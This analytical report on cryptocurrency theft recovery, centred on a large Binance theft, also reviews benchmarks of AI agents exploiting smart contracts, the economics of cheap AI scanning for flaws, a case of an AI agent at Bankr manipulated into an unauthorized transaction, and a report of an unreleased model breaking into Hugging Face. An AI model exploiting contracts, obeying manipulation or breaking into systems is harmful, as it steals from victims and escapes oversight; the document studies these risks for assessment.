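On November 18, the Abu Dhabi Global Market Courts, which serve a financial zone with its own commercial law, granted Binance a worldwide freezing order covering up to $6.5 billion. The order has been described as one of the largest ever made (Nagraj, 2026, *Binance Abu Dhabi mega-injunction ‘one of largest freezing orders ever made’*). Nobody has arrested the thieves, so it is directed at unidentified perpetrators. It comes with what DL News calls a "living list" of 26,000 addresses linked to the theft, and Binance can add more as investigators find them.

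So far, the order has mainly affected companies that had already frozen funds. The court told 18 of them, including Circle and World Liberty Financial, a company co-founded by President Trump's family, to keep the stolen tokens frozen (CoinLab's *Abu Dhabi court* (2026)). Before the order, an issuer that had frozen tokens voluntarily could have chosen to unfreeze them. The order removes that risk. Issuers do sometimes reverse freezes, and Tether has unblocked about 12% of the addresses it ever froze.

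Binance has had to rely on giving notice for the thieves' bitcoin. *Binance's Bitcoin Court Orders Test Legal Enforcement* (Thompson, 2026) describes Binance sending notices of the court orders in bitcoin transactions. The notices are more likely to influence whoever receives the coins next than the thieves themselves. An exchange that accepts bitcoin from an address marked with a court notice will find it hard to claim later that it knew nothing about the theft.

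The court was due to consider the injunction again on December 1. CoinLab's report of December 3 mentions the hearing but gives no outcome.

Binance now has proceedings in Abu Dhabi and the US government has its own in the United States, both over the USDC that Circle froze. The two cases don't conflict as long as everyone wants the tokens to stay frozen. They could conflict if an American judge ordered Circle to replace the frozen tokens with new ones for the US government while the Abu Dhabi court still required Circle to leave them untouched. Binance's injunction might also count as one of the legal restraints that would delay the transfer from Arbitrum.

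### Who bore the loss

Binance's customers have lost no coins. On October 30 the company promised to cover the full loss from its own money and its Secure Asset Fund for Users (SAFU), an emergency reserve. White had put the reserve at about $1.3 billion, far less than the theft, so most of the money had to come from elsewhere. Binance says that by October 31 it had replaced 98% of the affected assets and was buying the rest, which were harder to find on the market.

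Binance could replace the stolen money because it is so large. A post that White reproduces put the assets Binance held for customers at $144 billion, which makes the theft about 4.4% of them. By contrast, Bitfinex cut every customer's account by 36% after the theft it suffered in 2016. Binance replaced even the money that issuers had frozen, since it did not know when it would get that money back.

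Customers still had to wait for access to their coins, because Binance suspended all deposits and withdrawals on the night of the theft and reopened them in stages. On November 26, four weeks after the theft, it announced that withdrawals had resumed except on a few networks under maintenance (EconoTimes' *Binance Reopens Cryptocurrency Withdrawals After October Security Incident* (2026)). Until withdrawals reopened, customers could not move their coins off the exchange as prices fell, and no one has offered to compensate them for that.

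Paying customers in full also makes it simpler to decide who owns any money that comes back. Because Bitfinex repaid its customers only in part, they and the exchange were arguing over the same coins years later. Binance's customers have their coins back and so have little left to claim, and Binance has said it would use the Arbitrum funds to replace what it spent from SAFU and its own accounts. Competing claims to the frozen money are more likely to come from outsiders such as North Korea's creditors.

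## How much stolen money comes back

Five weeks after the theft, Binance had recovered 0.4% of what it lost. Several firms have calculated recovery rates across many cryptocurrency thefts, and their figures for 2026 range from under 1% to almost 11%. The figures differ mainly because the firms disagree about what counts as returned.

### Two counts for 2026

Blockaid's 0.8% recovery rate is based on 60 attacks between January and August 2026, in which thieves took $1.18 billion. Radar Digital reports that by September 2, victims had got back $9.8 million and another $81.4 million was frozen. In 55 of the 60 attacks, nobody froze or recovered anything.

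Global Ledger, a company that traces stolen cryptocurrency, reached a much higher figure. In *Crypto Hacks H1 2026*, its researchers Sypalo and Syrotin (2026) counted 224 thefts worth about $1.32 billion in the first half of the year and put the returned share at 10.86%, or about $143 million.

A third firm, CertiK (2026), counted $115.3 million in frozen and returned funds combined for the same six months, or 8.8% of the losses it recorded. Blockaid's combined total is close to this, at 7.7%. Global Ledger's figure for returned money alone is higher than either, so it probably includes money that the other firms treat as frozen or leave out.

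Sypalo and Syrotin's recovery total of $143 million may include one of two sums they discuss as recoveries. These are the $71 million in ether that Arbitrum's council took from the KelpDAO thieves, which they say was still frozen, and the $127.5 million that Tether put up for Drift's customers, which is replenishment. The total could include either sum but not both. Excluding the KelpDAO ether would lower the returned share to about 5.5%, and excluding Tether's money would lower it to about 1.2%, close to Blockaid's figure. Sypalo and Syrotin don't list the 16 thefts in which they recorded a recovery, so it is a guess that the total includes either sum.

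The firms also seem to disagree about negotiated returns. Sypalo and Syrotin report that the attackers of Resolv Labs, TAC and Rhea Finance kept bounties of about 10% and returned the rest. Unchained (2026) reports that Blockaid counted Resolv among the four largest thefts of the half-year, so a 90% return from that theft alone should have exceeded $9.8 million. Either Blockaid left Resolv out of its 60 attacks or the two firms disagree about how much was returned.

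Blockaid's 60 attacks are a selection, since the firm had verified 212 in the first half of the year alone. Those 212 had an average loss of about $5 million, compared with almost $20 million for the 60. Radar Digital does not explain how Blockaid chose the 60.

The two firms agree much more closely on how often victims recover anything. Blockaid found a freeze or a recovery in 8.3% of the attacks it studied, and Global Ledger found a recovery in 7.1%. If nothing else is known about a theft, the chance that the victim gets nothing back is therefore more than 90%.

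Even the total stolen is uncertain. Estimates for the first half of 2026 range from $972 million, by the security firm Immunefi (The Block, *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026*, 2026), to $1.39 billion, by Beosin (2026). Beosin includes a $150 million "rug pull", in which a platform's own operators steal customers' money. CertiK's November total includes an attack on the French banking group Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, which accounted for half of that month's losses (Rivas, *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November*, 2026). That money left through the group's own bank account, so recovering it depends on bank recalls and is weak evidence about recovery on blockchains.

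### Is the share rising?

Sypalo and Syrotin compare their 10.86% with 4.6% for the first half of 2025 and conclude that the balance is shifting toward defenders. Global Ledger's other figures make that conclusion doubtful.

The first half of 2025 was unusual because the Bybit theft accounted for almost half of that period's losses. Global Ledger's *The 2026 Laundering Race Report* (2026) reports that Bybit got back $38 million of $1.46 billion, and that victims across all of 2025 got back $263 million of $4.04 billion, or 6.5%. Subtracting the first half leaves about $124 million returned out of roughly $1.03 billion stolen in the second half, or 12%. The share returned in early 2026 was therefore slightly lower than in the previous six months.

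Global Ledger also counted as frozen the $162 million that Sui's validators blocked after the Cetus theft, although Cetus had the money back by June 2025. Counting it as returned raises the share of stolen money returned for the first half of 2025 from 4.6% to about 10%.

| Period | Returned, from Global Ledger's figures | With Cetus counted as returned |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8% | 8% |
| January to June 2025 | 4.6% | About 10% |
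| July to December 2025 | About 12%, by subtraction | About 12% |
| January to June 2026 | 10.9% | 10.9%, perhaps too high |

The 2024 figure comes from Global Ledger's *Crypto Hacks Report* (2025), which may use "recovered" more loosely. The corrected series stays between 8% and 12% and shows no clear trend.

The number of successful cases is weak evidence too. Victims recovered money in 5 of 119 thefts in the first half of 2025 and in 16 of 224 a year later. If the chance of recovery had not changed, a gap at least that large would still appear more than a quarter of the time.

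The frozen column also needs a correction. It includes $84 million from the Iranian exchange Nobitex, but those coins are lost because the attackers sent them to addresses that nobody can spend from.

All these counts miss slow recoveries. Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) bases each half-year's figures only on blockchain activity and disclosures from that period. Court cases take years, so money that victims eventually get back through them is counted as unrecovered. A count made at the end of 2016 would have shown almost nothing recovered from the Bitfinex theft, although investigators seized about four fifths of the stolen coins in 2022.

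### How soon the money moves

Thieves usually move the money before anyone can stop them. In the 59 attacks for which Blockaid had timing data, the median time to the first transfer was 17 minutes. The thieves made that transfer within an hour in 40 cases, including 13 within a minute.

Global Ledger's figure for 2025 is about 17 hours, but it is a mean, which a few slow thieves can raise far above the median. If nine thieves move the money after ten minutes and the tenth waits a week, the median is ten minutes and the mean is about 17 hours. Global Ledger also found that the money moved within 15 minutes in 58% of the thefts in the second half of 2025, so its median for that period must be lower than Blockaid's. The fastest thief took two seconds.

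North Korean hackers were slower to move stolen funds. In the six cases from late 2025 that Global Ledger attributes to them, the first transfer came after 54 minutes on average. Global Ledger takes this as a sign of planning, which seems plausible because a group that knows how it will launder the money has less reason to panic.

Victims seldom report a theft that quickly. In about 76% of the 2025 thefts, the money had moved before anyone publicly reported the attack. Sypalo and Syrotin found that the average time to a public report fell from 37.2 hours in early 2025 to 17.7 hours in early 2026. The fastest report in 2026 took 16 minutes, which is about how long thieves typically take to make the first transfer.

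Stolen money may still be recoverable after the first transfer. That transfer often only takes it to another address that the thief controls, where an issuer can freeze it just as easily. Issuers can act until the thief swaps the tokens for something else. Validators and councils can act until the money leaves their network, and exchanges only once the money reaches them.

Global Ledger measured one of these deadlines and found that in 2025 stolen money first reached an exchange or a mixer an average of 5.2 days after the theft. Sypalo and Syrotin found that the average gap between the public report and that first deposit grew from 50.8 hours in early 2025 to 75.5 hours in early 2026. They suggest that thieves now wait longer because exchanges start watching the stolen funds sooner. Because these figures are means, a few patient thieves may account for much of the delay. The figures also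 leave out swaps and bridges, so they are of little use for estimating how long issuers and validators have to act.

Global Ledger estimates that exchanges could stop about 98% of cases if victims reported within ten minutes, tracing firms labeled the thief's addresses within another ten, and software did the rest automatically. Reports now take about a day and a half, and labels take one to two weeks. Even with faster responses, exchanges could stop a much smaller share of the money, because they can block only what thieves send them, which was about $530 million in 2025, or 13% of the total stolen. Thieves also adapt, and in the second half of the year they sent exchanges less than a fifth of what they had sent in the first.

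### Three things that have to go right

Getting money back through a freeze or a seizure takes three steps, and a failure at any of them is enough to leave the victim with nothing. Let A be the share of the stolen value that someone has the power to stop, T the share of that which they stop in time, and H the share of the stopped money that they hand back. Then

recovered share = A × T × H

Blockaid's totals give the product of the first two factors. Of the $1.18 billion, $91.2 million was stopped, so A × T is 7.7%. Victims got back $9.8 million of the $91.2 million, so H is 10.7%. Multiplying the two percentages gives 0.8%, the share of the $1.18 billion that victims got back.

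The formula leaves out money that thieves return voluntarily, since nobody has to stop it first. A fuller version adds a term N for negotiated returns:

recovered share = A × T × H + N

If some of Blockaid's $9.8 million came from bounties, the true H was lower than 10.7%.

Recovery after well-known thefts fell short at different steps. After the Drift theft, A was about 81%, because most of the value passed through USDC, but T was only 1.4%, and H was still zero when Drift published its recovery plan. At Binance, A × T reached 45%, but H was only about 1% after five weeks. The Cetus thief began with everything on Sui, so A was 100%, T was 73% and H was 100%.

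Because the factors multiply, improving one of them helps little while another stays low. If everyone in Blockaid's sample had stopped money as successfully as after the Binance theft, but H had stayed at 10.7%, the recovered share would have been 4.8%. If H had been 100% and nothing else had changed, it would have been 7.7%. With both improvements, it would have been 45%.

In Blockaid's data, about $287 million, or 24% of the total, sits at known addresses in coins such as ether and bitcoin that nobody can freeze there. Drift accounts for $229 million of this. The money might still be recovered if the thieves make a mistake or send it to an exchange. The remaining 68%, about $800 million, has not been stopped and is not in this group, and much of it has presumably gone through mixers, bridges and exchanges.

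Whether stolen funds can be frozen depends on the network as well as the token. *Blockchain Freezing Exposed* (2025), a study by the exchange Bybit, found 16 blockchains that can freeze funds at the network level, by three different methods. VeChain was the first to write a blocklist into its software, after a theft of about $6.6 million from its own foundation in December 2019. The blocklist barred 469 addresses from signing transactions.

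A blocklist of this kind raises T but not H, because it stops the thief from spending the coins and doesn't let anyone else move them. Web3 is Going Just Great's *Polymarket users' funds stolen, again* notes that some networks that froze assets stolen from Binance might not easily be able to return them to the exchange.

### Comparing the tools

| Tool | Typical speed | What it needs | Best case | Usual case |
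|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank recall | Hours to days | Money still in the account, and the receiving bank's agreement | All $20 million sent to Sri Lanka returned to Bangladesh Bank | 58% frozen in the cases the FBI's team took up, with no published figure for returns |
| Issuer freeze | Under an hour at best, usually more than a week | The right address, tokens not yet swapped, and for Circle a legal order | 91% of the stablecoins stolen from Binance frozen | Much of the money gone before the freeze |
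| Validators or a council | Hours to two days | Money still on the network, and enough votes | 73% of the Cetus theft returned | No attempt, especially on Ethereum and Bitcoin |
| Hard fork to return funds | About a month | Nearly everyone who runs the network | All of The DAO's stolen ether returned | Developers refuse |
| Negotiated return | One day to three weeks | A thief who fears arrest or can't launder the money | All user assets returned to Poly Network | No reply |
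| Seizure and forfeiture | A month to five years to seize, then often years in court | The key or a cooperating business, then proof of ownership | 85% of Colonial Pipeline's bitcoin seized | A small part seized, and owners still waiting |

There is no example of issuers or the police returning a large sum quickly, so the "best case" for each is a freeze or a seizure. The tools that stop stolen money fastest are therefore not the fastest at returning it. Validators come closest to doing both, but only where a network is small enough to coordinate and willing to override its own records.

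Negotiation can be the quickest way to recover stolen funds. White's *Near Intents exploited for $3.8 million, recovers all assets* describes a theft from a service for swapping coins between blockchains. A day after the theft, the service told the thief that it had identified them. The thief returned everything the following day and admitted being in the wrong. Global Ledger considers such returns uncommon and doubts that they could work on a larger scale.

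Which tool matters most depends heavily on which thefts are in the sample. Protocols, governance bodies and validators accounted for $90.4 million of the $91.2 million that Blockaid counted as frozen or recovered. The $71 million from KelpDAO, which depended on one decision by Arbitrum's council, probably makes up more than three quarters of that $90.4 million. The other $0.8 million of Blockaid's total is too small to include the $3.36 million frozen after the Drift theft, which Blockaid may have credited to Circle's bridge instead of to Circle as an issuer.

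At Binance, by contrast, the issuers' freezes in the first hour made up more than four fifths of all the funds stopped by early November. The thieves in Blockaid's sample mostly held other assets or got rid of their stablecoins, and Drift was the only large case in which an issuer had hours to act.

Issuers were also freezing funds during those months. EMM Legal counts more than $2.24 billion frozen by Tether in a year, more than the total stolen in Blockaid's 60 attacks. Much of the frozen money came from fraud and sanctions cases, in which the holder may leave tokens at an address long enough for someone to trace them.

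### What one theft can do to an average

A few thefts account for most of the money, so the outcome of a single large case can change any of these recovery rates. Immunefi's figures for 2024 and 2025, reported by CryptoSlate, show a median theft of $2.2 million and an average of about $24.5 million. The five largest thefts accounted for 62% of the money stolen.

Global Ledger counted 34 thefts from cryptocurrency bridges between 2021 and September 2025, totaling nearly $2.9 billion. Victims recovered about $42.8 million, or 1.5%, not counting the $611 million that one thief chose to return to Poly Network. Including that money raises the share to about 22%.

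The Binance theft would have a similar effect on Blockaid's study, which ended two months earlier. Adding Binance's losses, freezes and returns to Blockaid's totals would raise the share frozen or returned from 7.7% to 39%, but lower the share victims recovered from 0.8% to 0.5%. Someone who saw only the first change would think defenders had become five times as effective.

Counting thefts instead of dollars avoids this problem but leaves very few successes. If Blockaid's 60 attacks were a random sample, its five successes would be consistent with a true rate between about 4% and 18%. The sample isn't random, so the real uncertainty is larger.

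Global Ledger acknowledges that some victims never disclose a theft, which can bias recovery estimates in either direction. Victims who lost everything may keep quiet to protect their reputation, which would make recovery look more common than it is. A company that gets its money back within hours may see no reason to announce the theft, which would have the opposite effect.

Both firms also have a commercial interest in these figures. Blockaid's products block malicious transactions before they happen, so low recovery rates help it sell them. Global Ledger sells monitoring to exchanges and benefits if faster detection appears to work. These interests may affect which numbers the firms emphasize, though they are not evidence that either firm adjusted its numbers.

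The typical loss is also much smaller than those in the headlines. The median loss CertiK recorded in the first half of 2026 was $138,703, compared with an average of $3.8 million. Arbitrum's council has used its emergency power only after thefts worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and every best case in the table involved millions. Someone who loses $138,703 is more likely to depend on a quick report to an issuer, an exchange or the police, and on the thief being careless.

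## What AI changes about the chance of recovery

Victims of small thefts often depend on the thief's carelessness to recover their money, and AI may make thieves less careless. It may also make theft easy enough to attract many more people. Both effects depend on how well AI agents can steal without an expert's help, which several research groups have measured in simulations.

### How well agents steal in simulations

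Smart contracts suit such tests because researchers can copy a blockchain as it stood just before a real theft, let an agent attack the copy, and count what it takes. In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with the AI company Anthropic, published SCONE-bench, a set of 405 contracts that thieves exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent gets a contract's code, a million simulated coins and an hour to find a flaw, and succeeds if it ends with at least 0.1 coins more than it started with. Ten AI models, with eight tries at each contract, together exploited 207 of the 405.

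Models may have read about these thefts in training, so the researchers looked separately at 34 that happened after the models' training data ended. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 together exploited 19 of the 34 contracts, for up to $4.6 million. Two contracts made up 92% of that sum, so the total depends heavily on which flaws an agent finds.

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) describes a test that OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm built from 117 serious flaws found in 40 security audits. On the tasks that involved stealing funds, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0%, while GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) objected that the models had probably seen the audit reports in training and that at least four of the flaws do not work as described.

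AI agents did much worse on newer thefts at first. In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) collected 22 real thefts from after mid-February 2026, too recent for any of the models to have read about. The best agent found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade. But when five agents tried to rob all 22 contracts, with up to six hours for each, none of the 110 attempts made a profit.

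Two months later, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) reported the opposite in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. They added 12 thefts reported since January 2026 to SCONE-bench, and Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected users, exploited all 12 contracts and took a simulated $35 million.

Mythos Preview is stronger than any model Peng and colleagues tested, but that can't be the whole explanation, because older Claude models robbed some of the 12 too. The rules of the tests probably matter as much. Peng and colleagues' agents had to obtain the tokens for each attack themselves, while SCONE-bench's agents started with a million ether and had eight tries. The eight tries are realistic, because a real thief can practice on a copy of the blockchain as often as they like. Few thieves have a million ether, though some attacks can be funded entirely with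 borrowed money.

Cheng and colleagues calculate that the amount Anthropic's models stole in simulation has doubled every 0.7 months since Opus 4.5. That rate, more than 100,000-fold a year, cannot last long because contracts hold a limited amount of money. The trend suggests instead that the newest models can rob most contracts with flaws like those in the test.

An AI agent can attempt a theft for very little money. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 200 past thefts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made 43.7% of the real thief's profit on average, at a cost of $2.39 per case. The researchers told the agents which function was flawed, so the score doesn't measure their ability to find the flaw.

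Flawed contracts also account for a minority of the money stolen. Unchained reports Blockaid's count that attacks on keys, passwords and the systems around them took 74% of the money stolen in the first half of 2026. Tests on ordinary software are more relevant to those thefts. Cheng and colleagues gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. Mythos Preview turned 21 of them into full control of the program, which no other model managed under the same conditions. An attacker who controls a browser tab is still several steps from an exchange's hot wallet, but the Binance thieves also started from an engineer's computer.

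### Small thefts that pay

A benchmark made of contracts that have already been robbed overstates a thief's profits, because the researchers know that each contract has a flaw. Xiao and colleagues therefore also ran GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 2,849 recently created contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 together.

GPT-5's runs cost $1.22 each and $3,476 in total, or $1,738 for each flaw it found. It took an average of $1,847 per flaw, which left $109 per theft before the cost of laundering.

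If a scan costs c and a fraction f of contracts have a flaw the agent can use, scanning is profitable when the average take from those contracts exceeds c/f. Here c is $1.22 and f is 2 in 2,849, which gives the $1,738 threshold. Xiao and colleagues found that over about six months, newer Claude models cut the computation needed for a successful theft by roughly two thirds. If the price of a scan fell by as much, the threshold would fall to about $580. A thief who skipped obviously sound contracts would raise f and lower the threshold further.

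Cheaper AI therefore adds more small thefts, whose victims have the fewest ways to recover anything. For one of the two new flaws, the researchers couldn't find a way to contact the contract's developer, and four days after the agent found the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

### Evidence of AI in real thefts

Simulations show what AI could do, but the evidence that thieves have used it is patchy. In one well-documented case this year, someone manipulated an AI agent at Bankr, a cryptocurrency service, into approving an unauthorized transaction and took $216,000, about 0.02% of the money stolen in the first half of 2026. Blockaid called it the first reported theft of its kind.

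The FBI gives a much larger figure for FaceStealer, a North Korean scheme that it says took more than $400 million in 18 months. The headline of The Hacker News' *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Stole Over $400 Million in Crypto* (2026) attributes the thefts to "deepfake video calls", but *The 6 stages of FaceStealer* (Matthews, 2026) gives a fuller account of what the FBI found, in which AI plays a small part.

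The hackers secretly record the owner of a hacked computer through its webcam. They take over the owner's messaging accounts, invite friends and colleagues to a video call, and send a link to a fake copy of Zoom or Teams. There they play the recording, claim that the guest's microphone isn't working, and talk the guest into installing malicious software to fix it. They then use the new victim's webcam to record footage for the next call. Lately the hackers have added AI-generated videos of well-known people in the industry, but investigators said the scheme still relied overwhelmingly on genuine footage, of which the FBI seized more than 900 recordings. So most of the $400 million was stolen without deepfakes.

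Nobody has shown that AI agents carried out the Binance theft, though the thieves did misuse one of the company's internal AI tools. *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack* (Roberts, 2026) concedes this, but argues that the speed of the attack and the spread of the money over thousands of wallets suggest that the thieves at least used AI to improve their methods. They may well have, but speed is poor evidence for it. Starting on July 30, 2026, thieves exploited a flaw in how Coldcard devices, which store bitcoin keys offline, had generated those keys. They emptied 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes, or about one every two seconds, according to *Bitcoin owners rocked by $116 million hack* (Grigera Naón, 2026). An ordinary script can do that once thieves have the keys, and the same is true of the Binance transfers.

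The weakest evidence comes from the most official-looking source, the OECD's database of AI incidents. Its entry *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* attributes the KelpDAO, Drift and Zerion thefts to North Korean groups using AI. An AI wrote both the summary and the explanation for calling this an AI incident, and the OECD warns that neither represents its official views. The explanation relies on a news article that mentions AI in scams, deepfake tools for sale, and autonomous agents. However, the Drift thieves met staff in person, and the KelpDAO thieves exploited a bridge with a single verifier. AI may have helped in either case, but a risk assessment should not count the two thefts' combined $577 million as losses caused by AI.

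### The thief's speed

Of the terms in the recovered-share formula, AI first threatens the share of stolen money that someone stops in time. For most thefts, recovery can't fall much further. Victims in Blockaid's sample recovered less than 1% of what was stolen, and thieves already move the money within minutes, as far as anyone knows without much help from AI.

In the large thefts, by contrast, the biggest freezes depended on slow or distracted thieves. The Binance thieves left more than a billion dollars in stablecoins untouched for over half an hour. If they had swapped all their stablecoins in time, freezes would have stopped only about $480 million, or 8% of the theft, instead of 45%. The KelpDAO thieves left $71 million in ether on Arbitrum for two days. An agent that ranked the stolen coins by how easily someone could freeze them, and sold them in that order, would have avoided both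 mistakes.

Even a perfect AI agent would have to find buyers for the stolen assets, which is hard at the scale of the Binance theft. AI is likely to reduce the chance of recovery most for thefts of perhaps ten to a few hundred million dollars, because the market can absorb those amounts quickly and issuers and councils now sometimes catch them.

Cheaper laundering would also make thieves less willing to negotiate. In the earlier example of a $40 million theft, returning the money was worth $19 million to the thief, and keeping it was worth $16 million after laundering costs of 60%. If AI cut those costs to 50%, keeping the money would be worth $20 million and the thief would refuse the same offer. The victim would have to raise the bounty from 10% to more than 12.5%.

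The evidence that AI could lower laundering costs is stronger than the evidence that it has. Identity checks are an obvious target. The Block's *North Koreans posed as US citizens to steal crypto and data* describes thieves who moved money through the mixer Tornado Cash to exchange accounts opened with fake Malaysian identity documents. Better forgeries would make such accounts easier to open, and the OECD entry mentions deepfake tools sold to get past security checks.

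Criminals also use AI against people who are trying to get their money back. The FBI warns of scammers who impersonate staff of its complaint center, using AI-generated videos and copies of websites to defraud people a second time. A victim who reports to a fake site loses the hours in which a real report could have led to a freeze on the stolen funds.

### Who acts for $1.7 million?

Thefts have become more frequent. Blockaid verified 212 in the first half of 2026, about 3.4 times as many as in all of 2025, and Immunefi counted 207, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit record high in H1 2026* (2026). Part of Blockaid's increase probably comes from closer monitoring, since Global Ledger's count less than doubled between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. Cheap AI scanning would produce a rise like this, but so would several other causes, and neither firm separates their effects.

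The four largest thefts took about $707 million. The other 208 took about $358 million, an average of $1.7 million each. Even that average overstates the size of a typical theft. Among the thefts that Huang and colleagues collected from 2020 to 2026, the mean profit was $2.1 million, but the median was $49,000.

A hard fork seems very unlikely for sums like these. Ethereum's developers refused one for Parity's $150 million. Among the well-known cases in which validators acted, the smallest loss was the $6.6 million stolen from VeChain's own foundation. In Huang and colleagues' data, about 41% of the thefts were on Ethereum and 48% on BNB Chain. BNB Chain's validators have halted the network, but over a $570 million theft.

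Arbitrum's security council could intervene in more thefts than it does. About 4% of the thefts in the data were on Arbitrum, so if that share held for the 208 smaller attacks, the council would have faced about eight in six months. It already has the code, and its twelve members could handle eight cases. But if it moved other people's money every three weeks, users might see it as policing them without a court to review its decisions. Unless it publishes conditions for acting, it will probably intervene only in thefts so large that few users object.

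Police do take small cases, but not always for reasons that help the victim. In the case The Block describes, the Justice Department charged four North Koreans with stealing nearly $1 million from two companies that had hired some of them as remote workers. The case mattered to prosecutors because of the suspects' government, and all four are still fugitives.

Recovery is more promising when one scheme has many victims. The FBI could pursue FaceStealer as a single case, and it seized the hackers' computer systems. The seizure should prevent thefts, but it doesn't return the $400 million. Some victims lost their money more than a year after the break-in because the hackers had waited for balances to grow, so the trail to the original call was already old.

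Since 2024 the FBI has also warned nearly 9,000 people that they were being drawn into cryptocurrency investment scams. FOX 10 Phoenix's *Crypto scam networks targeting Americans dismantled in global sting, 270+ arrested* reports that this prevented an estimated $562 million in losses, or about $62,000 a person. Police can evidently help with small sums when they reach victims before the money is sent.

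Recovery totals are much lower afterward. The Justice Department says its computer crime section has won court orders since 2020 for the return of over $350 million to victims, about as much as the 208 smaller thefts took in six months. The comparison is rough because other offices also recover money and the section handles many crimes besides cryptocurrency theft. Still, if AI doubles the number of small thefts, nothing suggests that prosecutors could double their work as quickly.

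### AI on the defenders' side

Defenders can use the same agents, and the best measured results come from using them before a theft. In Peng and colleagues' test, all or nearly all of the agents found the flaw in six of the 22 robbed contracts. If the developers had run a scan costing a few dollars, they might have prevented those six thefts, more than a quarter of the total. Preventing a quarter of thefts would save victims far more than today's recovery tools return to them.

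After finding a flaw, defenders still have to repair it or protect the money in some other way. In Huang and colleagues' test, the best agents repaired fewer than a quarter of the flaws without breaking the contract, even after being told where the flaw was and shown the attack. Most contracts in the collection can't be repaired, because only 153 of the 541 were built so that someone could replace the code. For the other 72%, defenders have to warn users to withdraw or move the money to safety themselves.

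Xiao and colleagues' agents found the other new flaw in a contract whose developers did not respond. While the researchers were arranging a rescue with the Security Alliance, an anonymous white hat recovered all the money at risk and returned it to its owners. The Alliance's safe harbor agreement would not have protected that person, because it covers rescues only once an attack has begun. Rescuers will face this problem more often as AI finds more flaws in contracts whose owners have disappeared.

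After a theft, AI could help most by speeding up the report. Thefts now take most of a day on average to become public, but software that watches every transaction could raise an alarm in seconds. The evidence is limited. Blockaid said its tracing helped quarantine about $7.3 million after an attack on Blend, a lending service on the Stellar blockchain, but it did not say how much of the tracing AI had done.

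False alarms limit how far anyone can automate the freeze itself. Suppose software checks a million transfers a day, of which ten carry stolen money, and wrongly flags one honest transfer in 10,000. It will flag about 100 honest transfers and at most ten stolen ones, so at least nine in ten of the transfers it freezes will be honest. Peng and colleagues note that current tests of AI agents, including their own, don't penalize false alarms, so a high score is little evidence that an issuer could trust the agent with its blocklist. A person would still have to check each alert within minutes.

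Faster detection would also not speed up the later steps. AI might reduce the time needed to prepare the tracing reports that courts and issuers ask for, but votes and hearings take time so that people can object.

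## Weighing reversible and irreversible harm in AI risk assessments

Assessors usually judge an AI model before anyone has stolen anything with it, so they can only estimate how much stolen money would be recovered. Treating every theft as permanent would be roughly accurate for most blockchain thefts, but it would ignore successful bank recalls and freezes that end in repayment. Treating frozen money as recovered would be a worse mistake, because victims may wait years for it or never get it back. AI companies and lawmakers have given assessors little guidance on how to count frozen money.

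### Reversibility in current frameworks and laws

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five tests for the model capabilities that the company tracks most closely. A capability must create a risk of harm that is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible to cause in the same way with older tools, and "instantaneous or irremediable". A harm meets the last test if people feel it immediately or no feasible measure could put it right.

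Because the test says "or", a theft that takes the money at once meets it even if every dollar can be recovered. A recoverable harm falls outside the test only if it also builds up slowly. If thieves used AI to drain savings accounts by a few dollars a month, the scheme would not meet the test as long as banks could refund everyone. An overnight raid on the same accounts would meet it, even if banks could refund those losses too.

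The test has little practical effect on theft by hacking, since OpenAI already tracks cybersecurity, along with biological and chemical weapons and AI self-improvement. The severity test sets a much higher bar: a harm must kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI doesn't specify whether to subtract money that victims recover. The $6.34 billion Binance theft was about 3% of $200 billion, so subtracting recoveries would make no difference for any theft so far. OpenAI says its safeguards also cover many lesser harms.

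In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi could find only one technical reason in the rules for OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion, which is that people can sometimes deal with a harm after it starts. The blogger accepts this as a good reason to leave a harm out, but warns that persuasion might prove impossible to stop or undo. Stolen money raises the same problem, because an assessor has to judge whether a harm is remediable before it happens. Before the Drift theft, an assessor could have reasoned that thieves would probably pass the money through USDC, which Circle can freeze. The thieves did use USDC, but Circle let almost all of the money cross its bridge.

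OpenAI may soon change these rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework after one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The changes announced in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) concern monitoring, alignment and security, not the treatment of recoverable harm. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the 2025 framework and found that the Astra model had met the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold. Later that month, the company was working on rules for safety cases, structured arguments about risk backed by evidence (OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*). A safety case would be a good place for a developer to state how much recovery it assumes.

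The European Union defines irreversibility more exactly but gives it a smaller role. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which developers of general-purpose AI models can sign to show that they comply with EU law, a systemic risk must be specific to the most capable models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and have effects that can spread at scale. Six other characteristics contribute to a risk but are not required. One is that the risk is "difficult or impossible to reverse", meaning it causes lasting changes that take extraordinary effort, resources or time to remedy, or that can never be undone.

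Most large cryptocurrency thefts would meet that definition. Even with the help of token issuers, prosecutors and a court, Binance had recovered almost nothing after five weeks. The definition also sensibly covers slow recoveries, since a loss that takes ten years to repair counts as difficult to reverse. But the code lists only four systemic risks that every signatory must consider, and theft is not one of them. The code would cover theft mainly when it results from a large-scale cyberattack.

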